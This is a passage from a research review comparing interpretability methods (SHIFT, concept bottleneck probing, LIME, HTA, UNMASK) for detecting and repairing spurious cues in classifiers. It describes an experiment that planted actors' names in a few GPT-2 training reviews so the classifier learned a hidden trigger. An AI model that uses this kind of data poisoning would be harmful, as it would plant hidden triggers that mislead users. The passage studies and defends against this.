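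|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Remove 55 units chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Remove 55 internal features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Train on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

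The groups are male and female professors and nurses. Predictions would match gender 50% of the time by chance. Concept bottleneck probing trains a classifier on how closely the model's activations match a list of concepts. SHIFT did better than concept bottleneck probing without any balanced data, and with retraining it came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to ordinary units but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

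This is good evidence that internal features can be used to repair a classifier, but weaker evidence that they reveal unknown faults, because the researchers who judged the features had also chosen the biased data and knew what the fault was. They also didn't compare SHIFT with input attribution methods such as LIME, which might have shown that the classifier relied on words like "she".

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on two larger models. Each cell gives accuracy on professions, then on the worst group.

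| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% / 4.1% | 70.8% / 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% / 86.8% | 94.7% / 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% / 43.7% | 77.1% / 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 90.3% |

Without retraining, SHIFT removed almost all the dependence on gender but was much less accurate than concept bottleneck probing on both models. Retraining restored the accuracy, so the remaining features must still have contained enough information about the professions. Yin and colleagues also developed a faster way to choose the features, which replaces interventions on the network with a regression. On the larger model it took 107 seconds instead of 908, with similar or slightly better accuracy. People still had to pick out the gender-related features by hand.

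*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version of the SHIFT experiment that selects features by their effect on a classifier instead of by human judgement. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that the score from this test shouldn't be used to compare autoencoders. At the standard setting, the score fell during training for two of four autoencoders, as if training made them worse. This problem with the benchmark score doesn't contradict the accuracy gains from SHIFT.

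### Actors' names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested input attribution and internal evidence on the same planted fault. They trained the language model GPT-2 to classify film reviews, and put one actor's name in a few positive training reviews and another's in a few negative ones. Although only about 0.3% of the training reviews contained these names, the classifier learned to rely on them. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they inserted the name planted in negative reviews, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when they inserted the name planted in positive ones.

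Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect, by patching activations, to an early layer of ordinary units and a few attention heads. The early layer adds information to the actor's name, and the heads carry it to the classifier's answer. Patching this path from reviews with the bad actor into the same reviews with a random name reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews.

They then built a score, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), that measures how much these heads change the answer in response to each word. They compared how well the scores from HTA, LIME and Integrated Gradients separated the bad actor's name from random names. The test used 1,000 positive reviews, each in two versions, one with the bad actor's name and one with a random name.

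HTA and LIME ranked the names about equally well, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, making a cutoff easier to choose. It also ran the network once per review, while LIME ran it 3,000 times. But HTA had an advantage in this test because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how this fault works. They warn that it could mislead on other tasks, for example by crediting a full stop where the network has gathered information from the whole sentence.

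LIME therefore found the fault about as well as the internal evidence did, without access to the weights. The internal evidence was more useful for repairing it. Misleading names lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points on average, and switching off the responsible heads reduced that loss to 6 points while changing accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point. Someone with only LIME's results could instead delete actors' names from every review, but many other cues are harder to delete.

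The other experiments don't allow such a direct comparison, because they differ in what the judges knew and in what counted as success:

| Experiment | Cue | Did the judges know the cue? | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Should I Trust You?* | Snow | No, but many guessed it | Students name the cue |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Tag, stripes or blur | One of two groups did | Maps mark the cue; people reject the classifier |
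| Marks and colleagues | Gender | Yes | Accuracy after removing internal features |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Actors' names | Yes | Scores separate planted names from random ones |

The 88.5% accuracy after removing features can't be compared with the similarity of 0.65 between two maps, or with the 25 of 27 students who mentioned snow. Marks and colleagues also didn't test whether people who knew nothing about the data would have found the gender cue, which would be the fair comparison with Adebayo and colleagues' uninformed group.

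### Searching for a cue nobody suspects

One way to help such people is to suggest suspect features automatically. Adebayo and colleagues tried this with ACE, which divides images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples they tested, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for concepts in the network's activations instead. On Waterbirds, a set of images in which the background misleadingly predicts the kind of bird, it reliably found a concept whose most typical image patches were at least 85% background. Measuring that percentage relied on outlines of the birds, which an engineer looking for an unknown fault may not have.

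Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, search for cues in text without using attributions or internal features:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run.
2. The program keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A language model rewrites inputs to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning relevant to the task, and the program checks whether the classifier's score changes.

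Step 3 is needed because a classifier may not use a pattern that is common in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. The method confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa used none of the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT relied on.

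The patterns included known faults, such as relying on negation or on words that appear in both sentences, although nobody had specified them in advance. Retraining with data balanced for the confirmed patterns raised accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points on a test designed to expose such shortcuts. But the search can only find a cue that the language model proposes and can express as a check on the text.
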